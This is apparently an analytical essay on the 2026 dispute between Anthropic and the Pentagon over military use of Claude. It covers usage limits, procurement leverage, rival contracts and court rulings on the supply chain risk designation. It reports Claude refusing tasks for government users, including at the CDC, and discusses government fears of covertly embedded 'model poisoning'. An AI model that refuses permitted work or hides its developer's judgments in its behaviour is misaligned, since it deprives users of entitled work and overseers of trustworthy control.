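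Michael had a reason to think an exemption wouldn't be enough. He had written to Amodei that the Pentagon makes no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. If the same software guides interceptors and attack missiles, lawyers will argue about where the exemption ends. A list of exemptions also covers only the emergencies that somebody anticipated. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. That is a fair complaint about standing limits, although it applies equally to those that governments impose on their own troops.

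The other evidence comes from the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, in which Palantir used Claude. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern.

The two courts read what appears to be this incident differently. The district judge noted that the record doesn't show what the question was about, or that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the use. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation, and said it left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

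A customer who hears such a question may well wonder whether the company will interfere in the next operation. But Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or switch off Claude Gov, so it could not act on any disapproval during a mission. On this evidence, Anthropic had two standing limits and may once have suggested a bad way of making exceptions to them.

### Elected leaders and commanders, within the law

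Michael told Fortune (2026) that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can call a defense secretary to testify, but the public has no comparable power over Amodei. Another, practical argument is that a military that buys from eight suppliers under eight usage policies has to keep track of what it may use each tool for. Somebody also has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. Under "any lawful use", that decision is made by a military lawyer, who has to judge the legality of operations anyway.

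Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But authority over the armed forces doesn't automatically include authority over what their suppliers must sell. A general's authority to order a night attack, for example, doesn't give him a right to a company's night-vision goggles.

The main objection to "any lawful use" is that the law may not foresee what AI makes possible. For example, Amodei notes that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless by itself, but a powerful model can combine them into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and for millions of people. Until recently, this would have taken so much work that people were protected without a statute.

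Michael answered that the Pentagon "will ALWAYS adhere to the law". An official also told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". Neither statement answers the objection, which is that the law permits too much even if the Pentagon obeys it. If the Pentagon really has no plans for either use, the two limits would have barely constrained it, but Anthropic also gave up a large customer to prevent something that nobody was about to do.

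The law also restricts autonomous weapons less than it seems to. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that Anthropic's demands largely match existing rules, according to The Decoder. She pointed to Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a contract that defers to it gives little protection if the rules change. The word "appropriate" also leaves room for weapons that Anthropic would not allow.

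### A developer's right to decline

A company normally chooses what it sells and to whom. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei claimed no right to the Pentagon's business, and wrote that choosing contractors was "the Department's prerogative". On this view, a developer can refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong without overruling a commander, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

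The two limits are not equally well supported. The limit on autonomous weapons rests mainly on a factual claim about reliability, where the developer has expertise and better models or tests could change the answer. The limit on domestic surveillance rests mostly on a moral judgment about what a free society should permit, and an AI executive has no more expertise on that than any other citizen. Anthropic did raise the danger of collecting too much by accident, but Amodei would presumably object even more to a model that carried out the surveillance perfectly.

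A company doesn't need military expertise to refuse a use of its model, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet without being an authority on politics. The objection that such a refusal is undemocratic is stronger when the military has few other suppliers. In February, Claude was among the only models available for classified work, so a limit in Anthropic's contract came close to being a limit on any military use of frontier models on classified networks. When there are several approved suppliers, the same limit is one company's decision about its own product. But if all of them adopted it, they would in effect have set a rule for the armed forces that nobody voted on.

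Shoker thinks that none of the leading developers has a coherent policy on military use, and that they keep the terms vague on purpose to give their leaders flexibility. Vague terms weaken the best argument for standing limits, which is that commanders can know them in advance. If only the chief executive can say what the policy means, commanders have to ask him, and the limit looks much more like a veto.

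The district judge and the appeals court disagreed about Anthropic, but both accepted that a developer that refuses the military's terms can lose the sale. The judge wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and the appeals court held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The legal dispute was over what else the government may take away from such a developer.

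### Rules from Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks neither side should have been deciding how the military could use Anthropic's model. The day after the February 24 meeting, he argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the two sides were fighting because Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI. If Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, he wrote, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat of compulsion would never have arisen.

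Unlike a contract, a statute would bind every supplier, including those with no objection to surveillance, and it would outlast both the president and the company's chief executive. Anthropic's contractual limit doesn't protect an American whose movements the government analyzes with Grok instead of Claude. Congress could also close the gap in the law, for instance by requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy location records.

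Rozenshtein's prediction seems right for surveillance but less so for weapons. A law that allowed autonomous weapons under certain conditions would not make Claude any better at telling a tank from a school bus, and Anthropic could still refuse for that reason. A statute might also permit something a developer thinks is wrong. The developer would again have to decide whether to refuse on grounds of conscience, but refusing would now mean defying a public vote rather than a defense secretary.

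The other difficulty is that Congress can take years to pass a bill, while developers replace their models every few months. When Google reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in the spring, Axios reported that Congress was stalling on military AI. Late rules are still useful, but until they pass, someone has to decide how the military may use these models.

President Trump then issued his own rules in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates to June 6. He told national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," held commanders responsible for compliance, and gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The administration's earlier directives had avoided such restrictions, according to the Arms Control Association.

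The memorandum's surveillance ban covers only what was already illegal. It still allows buying records without a warrant, the lawful practice Amodei gave as an example. Small Wars Journal counted the ban among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but called its enforcement mechanisms "thin". Nobody can sue on the basis of the memorandum, and a later president can replace it as easily as Trump replaced his predecessor's.

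The memorandum's rules for suppliers are much firmer. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This plainly rules out a company veto over operations. It is less clear whether a contract clause that forbids a use counts as a capability to "prevent use" if the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

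### Missiles, speed limits and surgeons

Suppose a manufacturer sells missiles on the condition that nobody fires them at power stations. People who would support that rule as a law may still find it presumptuous as a term of sale, because the manufacturer knows about range and fuses but has no special knowledge of which targets matter or when hitting them is lawful. An army can refuse the condition, but if it agrees and then fires at power stations anyway, it has broken its word.

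Anthropic's surveillance limit resembles this condition more than its weapons limit does. But mass surveillance would target the citizens who are supposed to hold the government to account, and they can't easily vote against a program they don't know about. So the argument that voters have authorized their leaders to decide is weaker for secret surveillance at home than for a bombing abroad.

An aircraft maker that states a maximum speed is issuing a warning, not a veto. A pilot may still exceed the limit to escape a missile and risk losing a wing. Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons also concerns reliability, but Anthropic prohibited the use instead of warning against it. If reliability were the only concern, it could have given the Pentagon its test results and let the Pentagon decide whether to take the risk. The best defense of the prohibition is probably that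 much of the risk falls on civilians, who never agreed to take it.

Engineers can predict fairly well when a wing will break. Predicting a model's behavior is harder than testing whether a metal withstands heat, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), who wondered whether even a one-in-a-million chance of a surprise might be too catastrophic to accept. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it also makes it harder for a developer to insist that it knows exactly where the limits on military use should be.

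A surgeon may refuse an operation that she thinks harmful or wrong, even if the patient wants it and the law allows it. But she may not walk out once she has started, and most people would give her less freedom to refuse if she were the only surgeon within reach in an emergency. Anthropic seems to have respected the duty not to walk out, since Amodei promised to keep Claude available while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the company, because a surgeon does the cutting herself, whereas a developer supplies a tool that others use. The developer therefore bears less of the blame and has a weaker claim to refuse on grounds of conscience.

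A model can also decline a task because of its training. Michael raised this concern on a podcast quoted by Semafor, saying that Claude might have a "policy bias" from its constitution, the set of principles Anthropic trains it to follow, and that he didn't want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the same concern, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two disputed uses both by contract and through safeguards in the model. The district court, which looked specifically at Claude Gov, found that Claude Gov's usage policy was a purely contractual limit.

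These accounts are compatible if training makes Claude reluctant to do some things without reliably enforcing the contract. A trained refusal could be worse for a commander than a contract clause, because it comes without notice. But "veto" describes it poorly, since nobody at the company decides on it and, with Claude Gov, nobody there would see it. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't remove these refusals, because the Pentagon would still receive the model as Anthropic trained it. The Pentagon would have to find the refusals in testing or ask for a version that refuses less.

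A military may not want a model that never refuses. Soldiers are supposed to disobey plainly illegal orders, and large-scale illegality has usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. A model that carries out every instruction removes that check. But a model that refuses illegal instructions depends on someone's interpretation of the law, which at present would mostly be the developer's, because the developer does most of the training.

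## Purchasing power as an alternative to compulsion

Procurement leverage is the influence a government has as a customer, because it can set terms, choose among suppliers and walk away. Its strength depends on what each side would lose without a deal. A military can insist on its terms if it has three good alternatives, unless the sale matters so little to the company that it can refuse them. The fourth premise of the readiness argument is that this influence is too weak to secure the models that armed forces need. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested that premise under fairly hard conditions, because the Pentagon had to replace a model it was using in a war.

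### What a military can ask for

Besides setting the price and the permitted uses, a government contract can commit a developer not to withdraw a model during an operation, to keep delivering new versions for some years, and to help the government move to another supplier if the two seriously disagree. The developer can break these promises, but it then owes damages and will struggle to win its next government contract.

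A supplier's promises are worth more to a buyer that can switch suppliers. Vincent reported that in September Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon could have had a choice much earlier. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards along with Anthropic in July 2025. But an award doesn't put a model on a secret network, and the Pentagon's threat to switch is not very credible until a rival's model is running there.

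Suppliers need security clearances and certification to compete for this work. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months. In June 2025 Claude also passed FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, at the highest level for unclassified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These approvals give a supplier something to lose, since they take a long time to get and are of little use outside government. But they also weaken the buyer's position, because the existing supplier has no competition while rivals wait for approval. A military that wants leverage should therefore approve several models before it needs them.

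A fixed copy of the weights on government machines protects the military if the developer withdraws the current model, as Claude Gov shows. But having the copy doesn't give the military a legal right to run it after the contract ends. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the federal government, included a license that the supplier could not revoke during the contract (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A military could also pay for the right to use the last delivered version for a year after the contract ends. That would have covered the seven months or so that the Pentagon needed to replace Claude. Not every developer will sell this right, though. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud partly because it does not want them in weapons.

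Guaranteed notice of changes addresses the more everyday risk that a new version may be worse at the buyer's particular task. Under the GSA draft, a supplier had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new versions side by side before retiring the old one, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. It also had to report within seven days any change that made the model more biased or weakened its safety limits. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the final clause, which combines notice with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs itself. That seems right, because a buyer can't judge from a retirement date alone whether the next model will do the job. But 30 days is only enough for moving to the same developer's next model, and the Pentagon took many times longer to switch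 developers.

Open-weight models strengthen the military's bargaining position even if it never uses them, because it can fall back on one if every vendor's terms are unacceptable. How much they help depends on how good the trustworthy ones are. The GSA draft would have banned all foreign AI, including the Chinese models that Grogan ranks among the best open ones.

The government could train its own model as a similar fallback, but the sources disagree widely about the cost. Amodei predicted in 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan replies that DeepSeek's cheap model showed that such spending was unnecessary. If Amodei was right, training one model would cost 25 to 50 times as much as the Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic, which makes buying look much cheaper. A government laboratory would also need researchers whom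 the companies pay very well, and running one is a form of public ownership rather than procurement.

### What the Pentagon got from other developers

xAI was the first of Anthropic's rivals to agree. On February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Axios reported a deal to use Grok on classified systems, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren, Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*. The terms of that deal are not public.

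OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It published parts of the contract, which allows classified use "for all lawful purposes". The contract says the Pentagon will not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, despite the similar wording, because it forbids only what the rules already forbid. OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards and on keeping the model off devices in the field.

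OpenAI got more on surveillance. On March 2 the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". They wrote that this covers tracking people through personal data the government has bought, which was Amodei's example of a lawful but dangerous practice. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The Pentagon thus accepted a written limit on a lawful practice, only days after calling such limits unworkable. This was a real concession, although the word "intentionally" and the opening phrase "consistent with applicable laws" leave room for argument.

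OpenAI also claims that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand now, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but the ban on directing weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", without a date.

Google followed in late April with a deal for "all lawful use" on classified systems, which Axios described as more permissive than OpenAI's. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster summarizing a report by The Information. "Should not" is weak contract language, and without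 a veto Google has few ways to enforce it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, Fortune (2026) reported.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced its eight agreements for classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that all eight are for "lawful operational use", but the announcement did not include the contracts. In July, Warren asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection. That company had not yet released a model, so the eight agreements don't amount to eight working alternatives to Claude.

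Replacing Claude took most of the year. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago". He said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had an incentive to praise the replacements, and the Pentagon has published no comparison. But the Pentagon probably would not have moved Maven, its targeting system, first if the replacements had been much worse.

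ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform that Anthropic had been negotiating over (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

### The contract clause for the whole government

The GSA tried to get similar terms from every company that sells AI through its contracts. Its March draft gave the government a license to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. The draft would not have required developers to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained. It would also have let agencies test a system with their own benchmarks at any time and suspend its use if the results were poor.

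Companies objected strongly, and in June the GSA conceded the main point. The revised clause limited the license to the purposes of each contract and exempted contractors from disclosing model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American models as much as possible.

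The final clause took effect on October 19. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) explains that the GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules, which let agencies use the clause before the formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, and usage policies that don't conflict with it still apply.

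The Pentagon got a broad license from nearly every developer it approached, while the GSA had to back down after asking the whole industry for much the same thing. One likely reason is that the Pentagon could bargain with each company separately and offer something valuable in return. The GSA's clause would have applied to thousands of ordinary contracts at once, including those of companies that resell someone else's model and can't promise how it will behave.

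### What $200 million a year or two is worth

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was capped at $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, and the Pentagon could have spent much less.

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, a few months before the agreement, and at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. One year of the agreement was worth about 0.16 percent of the first valuation and 0.03 percent of the second. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the February round, 150 times the value of the whole agreement.

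Revenue is a fairer comparison, since a valuation reflects many years of expected profits. Anthropic told the district court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, Anthropic expected at least that much revenue, and the agreement was at most 5 percent of it. A company can give up a customer of that size on principle and still pay its staff. The share was probably well below 5 percent, because the measures were unlikely to eliminate all of Anthropic's sales.

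A hypothetical maker of drone navigation software might have sales of $150 million a year, $100 million of them to the Pentagon, and a valuation of $600 million. The Pentagon pays it the same amount it could have paid Anthropic, but here the money is two-thirds of revenue and a sixth of the company's value. If the Pentagon stopped buying, the company would have to lay off most of its employees or find a buyer, so it will accept almost any lawful term. Traditional arms makers such as Lockheed Martin are in a similar position, since few private customers want a fighter jet and foreign sales need U.S. government approval.

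On these numbers, the Pentagon has a great deal of leverage over its traditional suppliers and very little over a frontier developer. Yet Google, a far richer company than Anthropic, accepted more permissive terms than OpenAI did, which contract revenue can't explain. Developers may also value the Pentagon as a customer because they want influence over how the military uses AI, a reputation for reliability that helps them sell to banks and hospitals, or the goodwill of an administration that can regulate them. OpenAI gave a less self-interested reason, writing that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models".

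Other customers can push a company in the opposite direction. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after OpenAI announced its deal, and that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. OpenAI added the surveillance terms within the same few days. It credited them to its discussions with the Pentagon, though customers' anger may have helped.

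### Whether buying is enough

The best evidence that buying is enough is that the Pentagon found other suppliers without forcing anyone to supply a model or taking over a company. Nine weeks after the deadline it had given Anthropic, it had agreements with eight companies, and four months later most of its classified work ran on models other than Anthropic's. An agreement with Anthropic may also have been possible. On March 4, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

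The new agreements also put pressure on Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push the company to drop its objections to "any lawful use". She disapproves, but buyers normally use one supplier's offer to press another. Her real complaint is that a license for all lawful uses invites abuse. That would be a good reason for Congress to restrict the uses, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon bargained improperly.

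This evidence is limited, however, because most of the companies signed after they had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the developers, which suggests that price was not its only concern. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the Pentagon's success came from money and how much from fear. Fear is least likely to explain xAI's deal, which came before the ultimatum, although officials had already been threatening Anthropic in the press for a week.

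Another reason for doubt is that one company may make the only adequate model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it first offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that the district court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month, even though the Pentagon was trying to stop using Claude. Eight other suppliers apparently couldn't provide a substitute. But a developer that refuses two uses may willingly help with many others, and the government didn't need to compel Anthropic to get Mythos. Anthropic briefed officials before the release, gave government partners access, and helped secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

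The delay is a more serious problem. The Pentagon could take months to replace Claude because Anthropic kept supplying it in the meantime. A hostile supplier might have stopped at once, at least where it controlled the servers. But a buyer can remove most of this risk in advance by paying for a licensed copy and an approved second model.

Suppliers could also all refuse the same use. OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and if they had also insisted on Anthropic's contract terms, the Pentagon would have had few other suppliers. Each instead found wording it could accept. With this many suppliers, a common refusal is hard to sustain because the first company to give in gets the business. Such a refusal is most likely when nearly everyone in the industry finds a use abhorrent, and a military might do well to treat it as a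 warning about that use.

Companies can also decline particular jobs while accepting a broad license. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use what it has bought for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't oblige the developer to build something new, so the Pentagon has to find a company that wants that work.

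The fourth premise is therefore true only in an emergency, when a single company makes a model that the military can't do without, the company refuses to sell at any price, and there is no time to find or build a substitute. Nothing in 2026 was quite like that. Michael's own account suggests that the Pentagon bought badly by depending on one model, not that buying couldn't work.

### When leverage becomes coercion

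A customer that stops buying withholds only its own money. If the Pentagon had ended the $200 million agreement and given the work to xAI, it would have used a customer's ordinary leverage. Coercion begins when a government uses its other powers to make a company that refuses lose more than the sale, for instance by punishing it in markets where the government isn't the buyer.

The district court drew a similar line between "contractual power" and "sovereign power". Courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker because it needs to run its own affairs. The judge held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond a customer's role, partly because Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyer conceded that the more lenient test doesn't cover actions other than making and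 ending contracts.

Canceling the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, but the company feared the threat would cost it billions. Even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times as large. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. Most of the pressure thus came from customers who had no dispute with the company.

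The Pentagon can reasonably tell a contractor not to use Claude in software it is building for the Pentagon, since a buyer may decide what goes into what it buys. This costs Anthropic sales to a third party, but it concerns the military's own purchases. The contractor's use of Claude to answer its private customers' emails has nothing to do with those purchases. Trump's order to the civilian agencies is harder to classify. The Treasury is also a customer and may choose its own software, but it dropped Claude because of another department's dispute over weapons and surveillance, rather than because Claude had served it badly.

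Coercion may also weaken the government's leverage in later negotiations. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups argued that companies will reconsider selling to the government if an agency can turn a dispute over contract terms into a finding of supply chain risk. The groups represent contractors, so they have an interest in making this argument, and eight companies still signed up with the Pentagon soon afterwards. But most of those companies are very large and have the resources to fight the government. A smaller developer with one good model and a growing private business might decide never to bid, which would leave the Pentagon with one fewer competing supplier to strengthen its position in negotiations.

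## Excluding a company as a supply chain risk

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's product out of sensitive systems without following the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress created this power to counter threats such as malicious code hidden in a component. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth used it against Anthropic under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California could therefore strike down one designation while the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

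### Three ways to shut a supplier out

The Pentagon's mildest option is to buy from another supplier. It can do this without finding that the old supplier is dangerous, and nobody in the lawsuits disputed its right to do so. Lin's March injunction suspended the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other developers.

A designation also limits what contractors may put into the things they build for the Pentagon. An analysis in Just Security describes the older of the two statutes as a tailored authority for protecting the most sensitive military systems. That statute's rules don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract, so a shipyard's payroll program would normally be exempt.

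Hegseth's post of February 27 went much further, declaring that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a caterer on an army base from using Claude to plan menus, and Amazon, which hosts Claude for the military, from continuing to rent servers to Anthropic.

In court, the government conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, and argued that he therefore couldn't have meant what he wrote. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument and pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly, by declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already suggested that clients reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth had not withdrawn the post when she ruled.

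The government's lawyers described the designation itself much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. They said contractors could also use it as a general tool for writing national security software, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

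Cautious companies may not want to rely on such assurances. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company with a large Navy contract, replacing a chatbot costs less than arguing about which uses are allowed. A designated supplier therefore probably loses more business than the law requires.

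### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the military and was written by Congress in 2010. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the whole executive branch and comes from the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). Both define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a product, at any point from its design to its use, in a way that affects how it works, but differences in their wording later proved very important.

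| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
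| Products covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Officials must give it in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Replacing "an adversary" with "any person" brings in, for example, a disgruntled American engineer with no ties to a foreign power, but it leaves open what that engineer has to do. "Subvert" means to undermine, while "manipulate" can also mean to handle something harmlessly, as a pilot does with an aircraft's controls. Most of the argument about section 4713 is over whether Congress meant to include that harmless sense.

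Under both statutes, the official in charge must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 4713 also requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, who must find a "significant" risk, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

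### The Pentagon's reasons

Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated Monday, March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. Michael, who wrote the memorandum, said the company had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat".

One of Michael's arguments was that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on contract limits stricter than the law's, and that this met the definition in section 3252. But an open refusal is poor evidence of planned sabotage, because a company planning to sabotage the military would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

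Michael's technical concern was that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. In the memorandum, and again in a court declaration on March 17, he warned that the company might change Claude or shut it off during an operation. But Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov after delivery. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The concern they now raised was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a version before delivering it.

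That fear makes more sense, because a developer shapes every new version and tests can miss behavior that only a rare kind of request triggers. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so its case against Anthropic in particular had to rest on a lack of trust in the company.

Michael gave two main reasons for distrusting Anthropic. First, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which in Michael's view "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Second, he complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner" through the press during the negotiations. Lawfare reported that the government again expressed distrust at a later hearing, saying it feared undisclosed guardrails that reflect the company's private morality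 and could endanger troops and civilians.

In court, the government also cited a leaked memorandum in which Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal were "safety theater". Hegseth is very unlikely to have relied on it, because in the government's index the article that revealed it is dated March 4, the day after his decision.

Trust matters when a buyer can't fully inspect a product. If the Pentagon had caught Anthropic lying about its tests, it would have had good reason to doubt the next model too. But criticizing a customer in public mainly shows disagreement, and the executive's question led to no known attempt to stop the operation.

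The government also repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in its briefs. These refusals are better evidence in one way, because Claude did fail to do what a government user asked. But Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. A military planner could reasonably ask for a version with fewer refusals, which the Pentagon already had in Claude Gov.

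### Whether an open refusal is manipulation

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and doesn't cover a company's openly stated position on contract terms. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a vendor doesn't become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. She added that the designation would fail however much the court deferred to the government, because the government had given no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

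Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, in an opinion that Judge Neomi Rao joined. He wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and has blocked it from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

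According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a kill switch didn't change the result, the majority reasoned, because the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber" and needs new versions, which Anthropic will train.

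Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

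The wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" only before "introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it chose not to require a bad motive for manipulation. But if every deliberate limit on a product counts as manipulation, the other verbs add little, since a saboteur also manipulates the product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

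Henderson's reading seems closer to the problem Congress was trying to solve. The majority's concern is still reasonable, because the maker's good intentions do not help a commander whose software will not carry out an order. It is harder to say whether Congress wanted officials to deal with that problem by calling the maker a security risk when they could do so in the purchase contract.

### Three hypothetical suppliers

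Suppose a foreign manufacturer hides a backdoor in a radio so that its government can listen to American troops. Every judge in these cases would presumably let the Pentagon exclude the manufacturer under either statute. Officials wouldn't need to prove that anyone had used the backdoor, since both definitions concern a risk. Advance warning could also give the manufacturer time to hide the evidence. Lin accepted that the government can often skip advance notice for foreign actors, who may have no due process rights, or when there is a real emergency.

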